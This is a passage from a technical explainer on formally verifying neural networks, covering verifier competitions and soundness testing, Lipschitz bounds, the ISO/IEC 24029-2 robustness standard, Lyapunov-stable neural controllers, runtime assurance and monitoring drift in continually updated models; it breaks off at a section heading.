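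The competition also includes properties that engineers would want for their own sake and that, as with ACAS Xu, come from the physics of the application. Some networks predict how to run a power grid, and the property is that voltages, generator outputs and the loads on transmission lines stay within tolerance when demand varies. α,β-CROWN solved 68 of these 69 problems, proving the property in 62 and finding counterexamples in 6.

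### Can the verifiers be trusted?

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a verifier's claim that none exists is much harder to check. The competition does not yet require tools to produce a proof that a separate program could check, though Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal. Until then, a bug in a verifier could lead to a certificate for a false property.

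*SoundnessBench* (2024) describes a way to catch such bugs. The researchers trained 26 networks to give wrong answers on 206 chosen inputs while behaving well on almost all others. The usual searches for counterexamples miss these inputs, so a faulty verifier may "prove" that they do not exist. The 2026 competition included 60 problems of this type, some with planted counterexamples. α,β-CROWN answered 59 correctly and received a penalty on the other. NeuralSAT, the runner-up in 2025, received eight penalties. Vibecheck left seven problems unsolved but made no errors, and it received no penalties in the rest of the main track. That is impressive for a program written mostly by an AI, but the evidence comes from testing, and Vibecheck's code has not been proved correct.

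A high penalty count does not necessarily mean that a tool produced false proofs, because penalties also cover missing or invalid counterexamples. The tool Agate received 955 penalties, and its developer reports that a last-minute bug had corrupted its counterexamples. A perfect score can also be misleading. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, far more than α,β-CROWN, but Kaulen and colleagues warn that this benchmark contains almost no false properties, so it may not reveal whether a verifier is unsound. ACT also received ten penalties on other benchmarks. Its transformer result may be correct, but this cannot be confirmed from the competition results.

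Rounding causes errors even when a verifier has no bugs. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of operations matters. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 1 if the computer subtracts first, but 0 if it adds first, because it rounds the 1 away. Different chips add up a network's terms in different orders, and in the 2025 competition the organisers found counterexamples that broke a property on one machine but not on another. They scored the competition a second time, accepting counterexamples that missed by no more than a millionth, and the number of wrong or unsupported answers rose from 62 to 495. Most of these came from SobolBox, a tool whose "proofs" are openly presented as only high-confidence guesses.

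*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that most verifiers analyse the wrong network, because they prove properties of an idealised one with exact arithmetic while users run one that rounds. Airbus has a similar problem when it proves C code correct, because its aircraft run the compiled machine code. A certificate for a neural network should therefore name the number format, software version and hardware, and a change to any of them should trigger a new check.

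### Lipschitz bounds

The proofs so far each cover one region. A Lipschitz bound covers all inputs at once. It is a number L such that changing the input by some amount never changes the output by more than L times that amount:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L × |x − x′|

In the hand-worked network, we measure an input change by the larger of the absolute changes in x1 and x2. When both units are active, y = 2x1, so a change of 0.1 in x1 changes y by 0.2. No other case is steeper, so L = 2.

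For a large network, nobody can calculate the smallest valid L exactly, so the usual shortcut is to multiply the bounds of the separate layers. Here x1 + x2 can change by 2 per unit of input, and adding the two hidden units can double that, which gives L = 4. This is twice the smallest valid L, for the same reason that interval bounds gave 4 instead of 2. If ten successive stages each doubled the error, the final bound would be about a thousand times too large.

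A small L is useful because it certifies robustness with little further computation. Suppose the winning class leads the runner-up by 0.6, and each score has L = 3. Moving the input by less than 0.1 changes each score by less than 0.3, so the answer cannot change. The same calculation works for every future input.

*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) tried to build this guarantee into transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. The researchers limited the weights throughout training so that the bound could never exceed a set value. A small transformer trained on Shakespeare reached 60% accuracy with L below 2. A larger one, with 145 million parameters and L below 10, was trained on internet text and predicted 21% of the next tokens (words or parts of words) correctly, against 39.4% for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model, the researchers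 had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴.

A bound that large is too loose to rule anything out. The model's true sensitivity is probably far lower, since multiplying the layers' bounds together exaggerates it, but a certificate can rely only on a proven bound. At this scale, getting a meaningful bound meant losing about half the accuracy.

### What ISO/IEC 24029-2 asks for

The international standard *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, Part 2 (ISO/IEC, 2023), sets out how developers should use formal methods to prove that a network is robust. It defines stability in the static sense, as the extent to which a network's output stays the same when its inputs change.

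To assess a system, the developer describes it in a precise mathematical model, states the requirement mathematically, and then applies a formal method. The result is a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive answer.

The standard requires the developer to define the network's domain through clear, bounded attributes, such as the size of a face in a photograph or the angle of the camera. It also requires anyone who wants to prove that a network keeps performing well on noisy inputs to state a stability property. This can be a yes-or-no question about whether the variation stays below a threshold, or an open one about how large the stable region is.

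Stability alone is a poor goal, since a classifier that labels every picture "car" is perfectly stable. The standard therefore also defines sensitivity, which is how much the output varies when the inputs change. A good network should ignore noise and respond to informative changes. The note attached to this definition wrongly states that a more sensitive network is "less likely" to change its outputs when the input changes are informative. The 2022 draft stated this correctly.

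ISO/IEC also acknowledge that a local guarantee for one test image does not extend to the next. They say global guarantees need inputs with a clear meaning, and again give aircraft collision avoidance as the example. The standard provides only a method of assessment, so a regulator who adopted it would still have to set the threshold and decide how many inconclusive results to tolerate.

### The distance to frontier models

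The transformers in the competition have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and they classify only about 60% of images correctly. A language model with 100 billion parameters is more than a million times larger. Even on these small transformers, α,β-CROWN left 77 of 200 problems unsolved. Verifiers are improving, and Vibecheck suggests that AI can speed up writing them, but the number of cases they must check can still grow exponentially with the number of units. Statistical methods such as randomised smoothing and RoMA can handle larger networks, but they give a probability rather than a proof.

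The other difficulty is writing down a property worth proving. The safeNLP benchmark is the competition's attempt to do this for language. One of its two networks is meant to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, so that a chatbot can answer honestly. The designers took such questions and produced variants with misspellings, changed words and paraphrases. They used a separate language model, Sentence-BERT, to turn each variant into a list of numbers, then drew the smallest box containing all the variants of each question. The property to prove is that the network classifies every point in the box correctly.

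α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 1,080 problems, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. But a counterexample is only a point in the box, and it may not correspond to any sentence that a person could type. A proof does not cover a paraphrase whose numbers fall outside the box. Nor does it cover Sentence-BERT, which does most of the work of interpreting the sentence, because the verified part is a classifier with 128 hidden units.

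For a frontier model, the desired property might be that no request, however worded, produces working instructions for a weapon. A verifier needs that property written as inequalities on the model's inputs and outputs, and nobody knows how to express "a request for a weapon" or "working instructions" that way.

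## Can stability be proved when a neural network steers a machine?

Researchers can prove stability, in its literal sense, for small machines steered by a neural network. The condition of a drone, for example, is a short list of physical quantities, such as height, tilt and speed, and its accepted state is a set of values for them, such as hovering level two metres up. This makes a limit like "tilted by less than ten degrees" easy to write as an inequality, unlike "a request for a weapon". The proofs cover machines with up to about eight such quantities and take from seconds to hours of computing. They apply to the real machine only as far as the equations describe it correctly.

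### The conditions to prove

Let the state x(t) be the list of quantities at step t, and let u(t) be the command that the controller sends to the motors. Two equations describe the whole system:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t))

u(t) = π(x(t))

Here f is the physics and π is the neural network. Call the target state x*. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, look for a Lyapunov function V that meets three conditions in a set of states S:

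1. V(x*) = 0.
2. V(x) > 0 for every other state in S.
3. V(x(t+1)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x(t)) for every state in S, where κ is a small positive number.

The third condition makes V shrink by at least a fixed fraction, κ, at every step. If κ is 0.01, V falls by at least half every 69 steps.

The conditions apply only to states in S, so the machine must also be unable to leave S. Yang and colleagues choose a box B of states around the target and define S as the part of B where V is below some level ρ. They check that every step from S lands inside B. Since V cannot rise, it also stays below ρ, so the next state is in S. The machine returns to the target from any starting state in S, so S lies inside the region of attraction, which may be larger.

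A machine with a weak motor shows why ρ matters. Let x(t+1) = 1.05x(t) + u(t), where the motor supplies u(t) and can push by at most 0.1 in either direction. Without the motor, this is the unstable system from the first section. At x = 2, that system moves away from zero by 0.1 per step, the most the motor can cancel. No controller, neural or otherwise, can bring the machine back from beyond 2.

### The learner and the verifier

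To find a controller and a Lyapunov function together, researchers run a loop:

1. A training program adjusts two networks, one for π and one for V, until the conditions hold at a sample of states.
2. A search program looks for a state where a condition fails.
3. The training program adds any such counterexample to its sample and trains again.
4. When the search finds nothing more, a verifier tries to prove that B contains no counterexample at all. If the proof fails, training resumes.

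Suppose we run this on the weak-motor machine with V = x² and a box from −3 to 3. The first controller might be u = −0.02x, which gives x(t+1) = 1.03x(t). The search finds x = 1, where V rises from 1 to 1.06. Training then strengthens the controller to u = −0.1x, up to the motor's limit, and V falls everywhere near zero. But the search now finds x = 2.5, where the controller outputs −0.25, the motor supplies only −0.1, and the machine moves to 2.525. More training cannot fix this because the motor is already at its limit, so we lower ρ instead. With κ at 0.001, a verifier could then certify every start within 1.98 of zero.

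Earlier methods required V to fall throughout B, so they would have failed on this example until someone picked a smaller box. Yang and colleagues require only that, at each state in B, either V falls and the machine stays in B, or V is at least ρ, which means the state is outside S. When they trained a drone controller under the old requirement, the search kept finding counterexamples, but under the new one they got a proof. The change can also enlarge the verified region. In a two-dimensional example where the whole square B is safe, the older method certifies only the largest circle that fits inside it, which covers 79% of the area.

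Training also takes less time because the loop uses a fast search, which starts from random states and follows the gradient toward larger violations. The slower verifier, α,β-CROWN, runs only after training.

The first two conditions need no search if the network's design guarantees them. In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) use networks whose structure keeps V positive away from the target. They can then enlarge the verified region without retraining, and tested the method on a pendulum and a path-following task.

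### From two states to eight

Neural networks served as Lyapunov functions as early as the 1990s, but *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) credits Chang, Roohi and Gao's *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019) with popularising the joint training of the Lyapunov function and the controller. Their training loop used a logic solver to find counterexamples, and according to Yang and colleagues it struggled with systems of more than two states. By 2023, a method from Wu, Clark, Kantaros and Vorobeychik could handle a four-state system, a cart balancing a pole. Wu and colleagues also reported success on a six-state aircraft model, but Yang and colleagues found that the code had skipped some of the states it was meant to check. A regulator who accepted the original result would therefore have certified a controller because of a programming error. The corrected code could no longer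 train a controller for that aircraft.

Yang and colleagues took 1.1 hours to verify a controller for a six-state drone that moves in a vertical plane. They then tried a harder version in which the controller cannot read the drone's state directly. It receives six distance measurements from a laser scanner, and another network estimates the state from them. The proof must also cover errors in the estimate, so the system has eight quantities, four for the drone and four for the errors. Verification took 8.9 hours.

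Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, made such controllers easier to verify by using the verifier's calculations during training. Their program trains on small pieces of the box rather than single counterexamples. It computes a guaranteed bound for each piece, adjusts the networks to improve the bounds, and splits the pieces that remain difficult. For the laser-guided drone, the number of pieces grew from 44,032 to about 20 million, and 94% of them passed by the end of training. α,β-CROWN verified the rest in 0.8 hours. Starting from the undivided box, it had not finished after 12 hours.

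The verified region had 164 times the volume of the one Yang and colleagues had obtained. Volume grows very quickly with width in eight dimensions, so a region only 1.9 times as wide in every direction would be about that much larger. The new region still fills only about 0.1% of the box, though a box with 43% of the width in each direction would have the same volume. For a two-state pendulum with a strong motor, the verified region fills 88% of the box.

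The Waterloo work on power systems, published in *Automatica* in 2025, aims to get as close as possible to the true region of attraction. In *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2023) train a network to solve Vladimir Zubov's equation, whose solution is a Lyapunov function that is zero at the target and rises to 1 at the edge of the true region. The trained network only approximates this solution, so a logic solver has to find the highest level at which the proof still works.

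The power system consists of two connected generators. Its two states are the difference in angle between the machines, measured from its normal value, and how fast that difference is changing. If a fault pushes the angle too far, the machines fall out of step. The solver verified the network up to a level of 0.742, which covers 82.5% of the true region. The usual non-neural method, which builds V from polynomials, covered 18.5%. Training took about eight minutes on a laptop, and verification took 56 minutes.

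The example has two states and no AI controller, and its only neural network is V, although the University of Waterloo presents this research as a way to check AI that runs power grids. A neural V is not always better than a simple quadratic formula. For a ten-state system, Liu and colleagues verified a smaller region with the network than with the formula. For a pendulum with an ordinary linear controller, the quadratic formula was enough to prove stability from every starting state in under a millisecond.

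*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) applies Zubov's equation to systems with a neural controller. The method simulates many runs, keeps those that return to the target, and expands the box-shaped training region to include the farthest states those runs passed through.

In November 2026, Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues reported a faster verifier in *Hyperlyve*. They build V from ReLU units, so its graph is a bowl made of flat pieces. The lowest point of a flat piece is always at a corner, so checking the corners proves that V is positive. The slope of V is constant within each piece, which leaves only the machine's physics to analyse. Their largest example with a neural controller is a two-jointed robot arm with four states. Its V had 3,010 pieces and took 53 minutes to train and verify. The final check took 143 seconds, while neither α,β-CROWN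 nor Vibecheck, the two leading tools of the 2026 competition, finished within an hour. Yarbrough and colleagues also proved that verifying a V of this type is co-NP-complete, so in the worst case it is as hard as verifying ReLU networks in general.

The verified boxes that Yarbrough and colleagues describe as larger than the regions of rival methods are not directly comparable to those regions. They show that V falls throughout a box, but a machine can leave a box while V is falling, as one of their test systems does immediately if it starts from a corner. The proof guarantees a return only from the largest set of the form V < ρ that fits inside the box.

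| System | States | Controller | Time | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor (Shi and colleagues) | 2 | Neural | 2 seconds | Return from 88% of the box |
| Two generators (Liu and colleagues) | 2 | None | 56 minutes | Return from 82.5% of the true region |
| Two-jointed arm (Yarbrough and colleagues) | 4 | Neural | 53 minutes, with training of V | V falls while joints are within 22.5° of the target |
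| Drone, state known (Shi and colleagues) | 6 | Neural | 49 seconds | Return from 1% of the box |
| Drone with laser scanner (Shi and colleagues) | 8 | Neural | 0.8 hours | Return from 0.1% of the box |
| Epidemic in ten linked groups (Yarbrough and colleagues) | 10 | None | 77 seconds, with training of V | V falls throughout the box |
| Ten linked oscillators (Liu and colleagues) | 20 | None | 13 hours | Return, proved in ten two-state parts |

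The last two rows show that difficulty depends on more than size. The epidemic model has simple equations and no neural controller. The oscillators affect each other only weakly, so Liu and colleagues could train a small network for each and then prove that the links between them don't make the whole system unstable. A humanoid robot has dozens of strongly connected joints, and nobody has verified a neural controller for anything similar.

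### The gap between the model and the machine

All of these proofs rely on equations that model the machine. Shi and colleagues assume that the physics is known, and Yang and colleagues allow for uncertainty only about the starting state. A real drone has a worn propeller, a battery that loses voltage, and moving air around it that the equations may not capture. In one benchmark of the verification competition, proofs are even further from the real drone because they apply to an approximation of its equations. Ladner and colleagues explain that the benchmark replaces the equations with a small neural network trained to imitate them, because this suits the verifiers.

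The remedy is to include an error term and prove the result for every error up to a stated size. Take the system from the first section whose region of attraction runs from −1 to 1, and suppose that the model may be wrong by e(t) at each step:

x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + 0.1x(t)³ + e(t)

For positive x, the model moves the system towards zero by 0.1x − 0.1x³ per step. If the error can be larger than this, V may rise. The pull is weak near zero, and it is also weak near 1, so the error damages the guarantee at both ends:

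| Largest error per step | Return guaranteed from starts within | System ends up within |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Returns to zero |
| 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.11 |
| 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.21 |
| 0.03 | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| 0.04 | No guarantee | No guarantee |

The verified region shrinks slowly at first and then disappears. The pull towards zero is strongest at x = 0.58, where it reaches 0.0385, and a steady error above that would drive the system away from zero wherever it started. A certificate that gave only the region for a perfect model would not show how close the machine was to this threshold.

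Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, apply the idea to neural controllers. They require the Lyapunov function V to fall even when the worst permitted disturbance pushes in the direction that raises V fastest. They drop this requirement inside a small ball around the target, so the machine is guaranteed only to end up near the target and stay there. For a pendulum with a disturbing torque and friction, they verified a region covering 72% to 75% of the states considered, compared with 29% for the 2019 method of Chang, Roohi and Gao.

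Wei and colleagues allow only tiny disturbances for larger machines. Wind may accelerate their six-state, 2-kilogram drone by at most 0.003 metres per second squared, which takes a force equal to the weight of about 0.6 grams. Their eight-state robot arm has links weighing 4 kilograms in total, and the permitted disturbance is a vertical force of 0.025 newtons, the weight of a US one-cent coin. An arm that picks things up would be outside its certificate for most of its working life unless the model included the load. Proving that V falls took 9.5 hours for the arm, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the computation grows rapidly with the number of states.

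Someone also has to show that the error bound is true. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* describes a method by Zhou, Quartz, De Sterck and Liu, who learn the model from data and use Lipschitz bounds to extend the guarantee to the real system. Suppose that measurements put the model's error at no more than 0.002 at every sampled state, that no state is more than 0.01 from a sample, and that the model and the machine both have a Lipschitz bound of 1.2. Between any state and its nearest sample, the model's output and the machine's can each change by at most 1.2 × 0.01 = 0.012, so the error is at most 0.002 + 0.024 = 0.026 everywhere. In the cubic system, that leaves a usable region. With samples twice as far apart, the bound rises to 0.05 and the guarantee is lost. The closer spacing takes 100 samples to cover the range from −1 to 1, but a system with eight state variables would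 need 100⁸, or ten million billion. The machine's Lipschitz bound of 1.2 also remains an assumption, since no finite set of measurements can rule out a sudden change between samples.

Learning from data does not remove the need for such assumptions. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) reports a controller for a levitated iron ball that passed formal verification, but it was tested only numerically, not on a real ball. Shen (2025), in *The First Open-Source Framework for Learning Stability Certificate from Data*, uses no model. Shen fitted a V to the altitude record of a Scandinavian Airlines flight that lost height over Greenland in 2024. For a normal part of the flight, the rate of change of the fitted V never exceeded 4.89, and Shen concludes that the aircraft was stable.

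This does not follow, because the program sets the limit of 4.89 afterwards, as the smallest number that fits all the samples, so some limit will always fit. A positive limit also allows V to rise forever. The program found no V for the minutes when the aircraft was losing height, but Shen rightly says this does not prove instability. The method might still be useful as an alarm, but it cannot support a certificate.

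### Runtime assurance

Engineers can avoid verifying the neural controller altogether. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, an advanced controller runs the machine most of the time. A runtime monitor tracks the machine's state, and a simple, verified controller takes over before the machine gets too close to a limit. The advanced controller can therefore be a neural network of any size.

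The difficult part is choosing when to switch, and a region of attraction helps with this. In the weak-motor machine, the backup controller can recover from any state within 1.98. The advanced controller's worst command is a full push outwards, which moves the machine from x to 1.05x + 0.1. The result stays within 1.98 if x is at most 1.79. The monitor can therefore leave the advanced controller in charge up to 1.79, but must switch beyond that rather than wait until x reaches 2, which would be too late.

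A control barrier function allows a gentler intervention. It measures how much room remains before a limit, and a filter corrects any command that would use up the room too fast. Let h = 1.98 − x be the remaining room, and require that at least half of it remains after each step. At x = 1.5, every command the motor can carry out is acceptable. At x = 1.9, only 0.08 is left, so the next state may be at most 1.94. If the network commands +0.1, the filter changes it to −0.055, the nearest command that satisfies the rule. Unlike a Lyapunov function, the barrier does not pull the machine to a target, so the network can steer freely, even badly, inside the limit. The limit must also be one the motor can enforce, since a barrier at 2.5 would eventually require a correction that the motor could not deliver.

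Ullrich and colleagues mention a related method, the predictive safety filter, which uses a model to predict several steps ahead. They judge that handing over to a conventional system at a safety threshold suits more kinds of AI than most control methods do, but limits what the AI can do. If the switch comes too early, the machine loses much of the benefit of the AI controller.

Aviation already has a standard for this arrangement, ASTM International's F3269, published in 2017 and revised in 2021. It describes how to use runtime assurance to bound the behaviour of aircraft functions too complex for the usual methods. The safety case rests on the monitor, the switch and the backup, so developers can apply ordinary software assurance to them.

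The best-known system in service, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, takes control of an F-16 when its pilot is about to fly into the ground. Fighter pilots can lose consciousness in hard turns, or become disoriented and crash a working aircraft. The US Air Force attributed about three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes, and began installing the system in 2014. The system continually predicts the path of an emergency climb and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. When almost no room remains for that climb, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity. By 2019, the air force credited it with saving eight pilots and seven aircraft.

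The pilot fills the role of the advanced controller, because a pilot is highly capable but cannot be verified and may lose consciousness. The designers ranked avoiding harm and staying out of the pilot's way above preventing collisions, because pilots would switch off a system that kept interrupting low-level flying. The system therefore intervenes at the last moment, which is safe only if its predictions are accurate.

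Runtime assurance needs a good model too, but only of the machine under its backup controller and only for a few seconds. In the weak-motor example, a modelling error of 0.01 per step would shrink the backup's region from 1.98 to 1.78 and move the switch from 1.79 to 1.59. Runtime assurance also requires sensors that can locate the machine and a safe manoeuvre for the backup to perform. A fighter can nearly always climb, but a self-driving car in the middle lane of a motorway has no equally simple manoeuvre, because stopping there is dangerous.

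## Can the drift of a model that keeps learning be bounded?

A certificate covers one version of a system, so a model that keeps learning after release is no longer the certified version after its first update. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) explain in *Provably Safe Model Updates* that developers cannot stop updating models because data changes, attackers find new weaknesses, and regulators change their rules. But an update can make a model forget an old task, and further training can weaken a language model's safeguards, even when nobody intends any harm. Repeating the whole validation after each update is often too slow or expensive, and sometimes the original data is no longer available.

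### Keeping the weights inside a certified box

One solution is to work out in advance how far the weights can safely move, then prevent them from moving further. Suppose a fraud model gives each transaction the score w1 × x1 + w2 × x2 and flags any score of 2 or more. Both weights were 1 when the model was validated. A known fraud has x1 = 1 and x2 = 2, so it scored 3. If each weight moves by at most r, the score cannot fall below 3 − 3r, which is at least 2 as long as r is at most 1/3. After each update, a program moves any weight below 0.67 up to 0.67 and any weight above 1.33 down to 1.33. The model will then always flag this fraud, whatever new data it learns from.

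Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues do this for neural networks. They apply the interval bounds from network verification to ranges of weights instead of inputs, and search for a large box of weights in which accuracy on a set of test examples stays above a required level. Extending the guarantee to other examples of the same kind requires a statistical margin. With 10,000 fresh examples and 95% confidence, the margin is √(ln 20 / 20,000), or about 1.2 percentage points.

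The box also limits what the model can learn. In one test, a network that had learned to recognise some handwritten digits had to learn new ones without leaving its box, and reached only 20% accuracy on them. Accuracy rose to 73% when the researchers froze 82.5% of the weights, using examples of the new task to choose which ones, but developers seldom have examples of future tasks.

Interval bounds also get looser with every layer, so the early layers of a deep network end up almost frozen. In the experiments with language models, the certificate covered a single linear layer, which classified text using numbers produced by a frozen model.

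*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies the method to agents that learn by trial and error. Engineers list the unsafe actions in each situation, such as stepping towards a hole in a frozen lake. Every set of weights in the box makes the agent choose a safe action in all the listed situations, so this guarantee needs no statistical margin. Agents forgot their safe behaviour under a common alternative that only penalises changes to important weights, because a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty. The demonstrations used small grid worlds, in which engineers can list every situation.

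### Models that influence one another

The most explicit proposal for certifying drift is Nagaraj's, from August 2026. It concerns a firm, such as a bank, whose models keep adapting and influence one another's updates because they share training data or a reward signal. Let w_k be how far model k has moved from its validated setting. Then, per unit of time:

change in w_k = −α w_k + γ Σ_j A_kj (Φ − w_j) + noise

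The self-decay rate α is how strongly each model returns to its validated setting by itself, and the coupling strength γ is how strongly the models affect one another. In the matrix A, the entry A_kj is model j's share of the influence on model k, and each row adds up to 1. The shared target Φ moves the resting point but doesn't affect stability, so we can set it to zero.

Nagaraj describes the coupling as a pull towards the target and the other models. But w_j has a minus sign in the equation, so when the other models move up, they push model k down. The danger is therefore that models that disagree will push one another further apart.

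Suppose that, of five fully connected models with α = 0.1, one is at 1, another is at −1, and the rest are at zero. The four models that influence the first have an average of −0.25, so they push it outwards at a rate of 0.25γ, while self-decay pulls it back at 0.1. The two rates are equal at γ = 0.4, and above that the disagreement grows.

The −0.25 is an eigenvalue of A, a factor by which A multiplies some pattern of displacements without changing its shape. The most negative eigenvalue, λmin(A), belongs to the pattern that is hardest to control, so the threshold is

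γ* = α / |λmin(A)|

In a ring, each model responds only to its two neighbours. In a star, one model, the hub, responds to the average of the others, which respond only to the hub.

| Layout of five models | λmin(A) | Exact threshold γ* | Threshold in simulation | Limit under the certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | −0.25 | 0.40 | 0.404 | 0.40 |
| Ring | −0.809 | 0.124 | 0.120 | 0.124 |
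| Star | −1 | 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.08 |

The star is the most fragile because its hub can move one way while all the other models move the opposite way. Adding a sixth model to the ring of five would lower its threshold to 0.10, because each model could then move in the opposite direction from both its neighbors.

The certificate is stricter than necessary for the star because it uses a simple Lyapunov function, V, which is half the sum of the squared displacements. If γ is 0.09, the hub starts at 2 and the other four models start at −1, V rises before it falls, even though the system is stable. The certificate requires V to fall from every starting point, so it rejects this system. Rejecting a stable system is a safe mistake, but the formula in an earlier draft gave a threshold of 0.20 for every layout, which would have approved unstable rings and stars.

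The ranking of the layouts depends on the minus sign. If the models pulled one another in the same direction, like the coupled pair in the first section, the worst pattern would be all five drifting together. The threshold would be α, or 0.10, for every layout, so connecting all the models would have no advantage. Models that learn from one another's outputs might well behave this way, so a firm would have to measure the direction of the influence before relying on the table.

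### When every model passes but the group drifts

Nagaraj also shows that a group can drift while each member passes its own check. He simulates ten models that do not influence one another, each with a four-dimensional state. Random noise alone keeps each model's V at about 0.025 on average, and a model fails if its average is more than twice that, or 0.050. Nagaraj then adds the same small hidden push to all ten. Their averages rise to between 0.036 and 0.044, so none of them fails, but the sum of the averages is 0.414. This is above the group's limit of 0.373, so the joint check raises an alarm.

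This result depends largely on the choice of limits. Each model is allowed to reach twice its normal level, but the group is allowed to reach only 1.5 times its normal level. Nine of the ten models would fail individually if the factor were 1.5 for both, and the joint check would also pass if it were 2 for both.

A joint check can use a tighter limit without causing more false alarms, because random movements partly cancel out across the ten models. But V is a poor way to use this advantage, because squaring removes the direction of each movement, so V is the same whether the ten models drift together or in ten different directions. Averaging the ten states first would be better. The hidden push moves that average by 0.094 in each dimension, about 2.6 times its normal variation, so a single reading would usually be enough to detect it.

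### A daily proof that cannot fail

A regulator might ask the firm to prove every day that its models are still stable. Nagaraj shows that the natural proof is vacuous, and that a system whose weights have grown extremely large passes it most easily. In that proof, the firm shows that, from today's weights, V is expected to fall unless it is already near its normal level.

The one-variable system x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + d(t) shows why. The random pushes d(t) average zero and have a variance of 0.01, so with V = x², the expected next value of V is 0.81V + 0.01. Suppose the firm must prove each day that this expected value is at most 0.9V + 0.01. The bound holds for every x with a margin of 0.09V, which is 0.09 at x = 1 and 90,000 at x = 1,000.

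The proof uses today's x and the assumed rule, but not the actual later values of x. If the real factor had changed from 0.9 to 1.05, x would grow without limit, yet the firm would still pass, and by a wider margin each day.

Nagaraj therefore proposes that the firm prove the condition on α, γ and A once for each configuration. If the firm wants to keep A secret, it can use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. For daily monitoring, the firm can check whether V is within its expected range, a check that can fail. However, in the workflow later in the same paper, firms are still supposed to submit the vacuous proof every day.

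A proof about the declared A cannot show that A describes how the models really affect one another. An examiner could test this by changing the shared target and measuring how quickly the monitoring responds. In simulations, the monitoring detected the change after 13 steps at γ = 0.20, but at γ = 0.05 it still had not detected it after 2,000 steps.

Nagaraj acknowledges the theory's limits. The equations are linear, and each model's loss, the quantity that training reduces, is a quadratic bowl with the same curvature in every direction and for every model. The losses of real generative models have many valleys, so the results could hold only locally, and someone would have to estimate α from observations. The variable w represents an "effective coordinate", such as a small trainable add-on or a summary statistic, rather than a model's actual weights. Nagaraj does not test whether any such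 coordinate obeys the equations. The simulations also use the assumed equations, so they confirm the algebra but provide no evidence about real models.

### Measuring outputs with KL divergence

Users care about a model's answers more than its weights, and Nagaraj suggests that future work could measure drift in outputs. Ullrich and colleagues had proposed a way to do this in 2025, using Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence as the Lyapunov function. For two probability distributions P and Q over possible outputs y:

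KL(P, Q) = Σ P(y) ln(P(y) / Q(y))

Ullrich and colleagues measure the divergence between a model's output distribution at each step and the one at the step before. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. They call the model stable if this divergence never rises, except when outside circumstances change.

They define stability as this decrease in the divergence, but they do not show that it occurs in any system, and they leave its evaluation to future research. A Lyapunov proof has to derive the decrease from the system's equations, as we did for V = x².

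The definition also permits unlimited drift. If a model's forecast is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the KL divergence caused by moving its centre is half the square of the distance moved. If the centre moves by 0.1 every day in the same direction, the divergence between one day and the next is always 0.005. Because the divergence never rises, the model counts as stable, although after 100 days the centre is 10 from where it started. Requiring the divergence to shrink would not solve the problem. If each day's move is 0.1 divided by the number of the day (0.1, 0.05, 0.033 and so on), the moves keep getting smaller, but their total grows without limit.

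The definition fails because the divergence is zero whenever the model stops changing, however far it has already drifted. A useful measure would compare the current model's outputs with those of the validated version on the same inputs. For the steadily drifting forecast, this divergence reaches 0.5 by day 10 and 50 by day 100, so it would eventually exceed any fixed limit.

### Detecting drift with CUSUM

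If nobody can prove a bound on drift, the operator can at least watch for it. The difficulty is that readings vary from day to day, so a small but lasting shift is easy to mistake for noise. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a rule from industrial process control that adds up small excesses until they become significant:

S_n = max(0, S_(n−1) + x_n − m − k)

Here x_n is today's reading, m is the normal average, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The rule raises an alarm when S_n exceeds a limit h.

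Suppose the reading is a model's distance from its validated version, which initially averages 10 with a standard deviation of 1. We set h = 5 and k = 1, so each day we add the reading minus 11. From day 4 on, the true average is 12.

| Day | Reading | Reading − 11 | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 13 | 2 | 3 |
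| 7 | 12 | 1 | 4 |
| 8 | 13 | 2 | 6 (alarm) |

A rule that raises an alarm only when a single reading is more than three standard deviations above average would have missed this, because no reading is above 13. A lower h would have raised the alarm sooner, but it would also produce more false alarms.

CUSUM detects drift but does not bound it. In this run, the model had been drifting for five days before the alarm, and a shift smaller than the allowance could continue for a long time without triggering one. The alarm is useful only if someone acts on it, for example by restoring the validated version.

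Nagaraj also recommends CUSUM, but the paper's formula adds the allowance instead of subtracting it, which makes false alarms more likely. The formula also accumulates the margin from the vacuous daily proof. That margin looks better as the weights grow, so S would stay at zero even as the weights diverged. Elsewhere in the paper, Nagaraj suggests charting V itself, which works.

### Why the yardstick must be frozen

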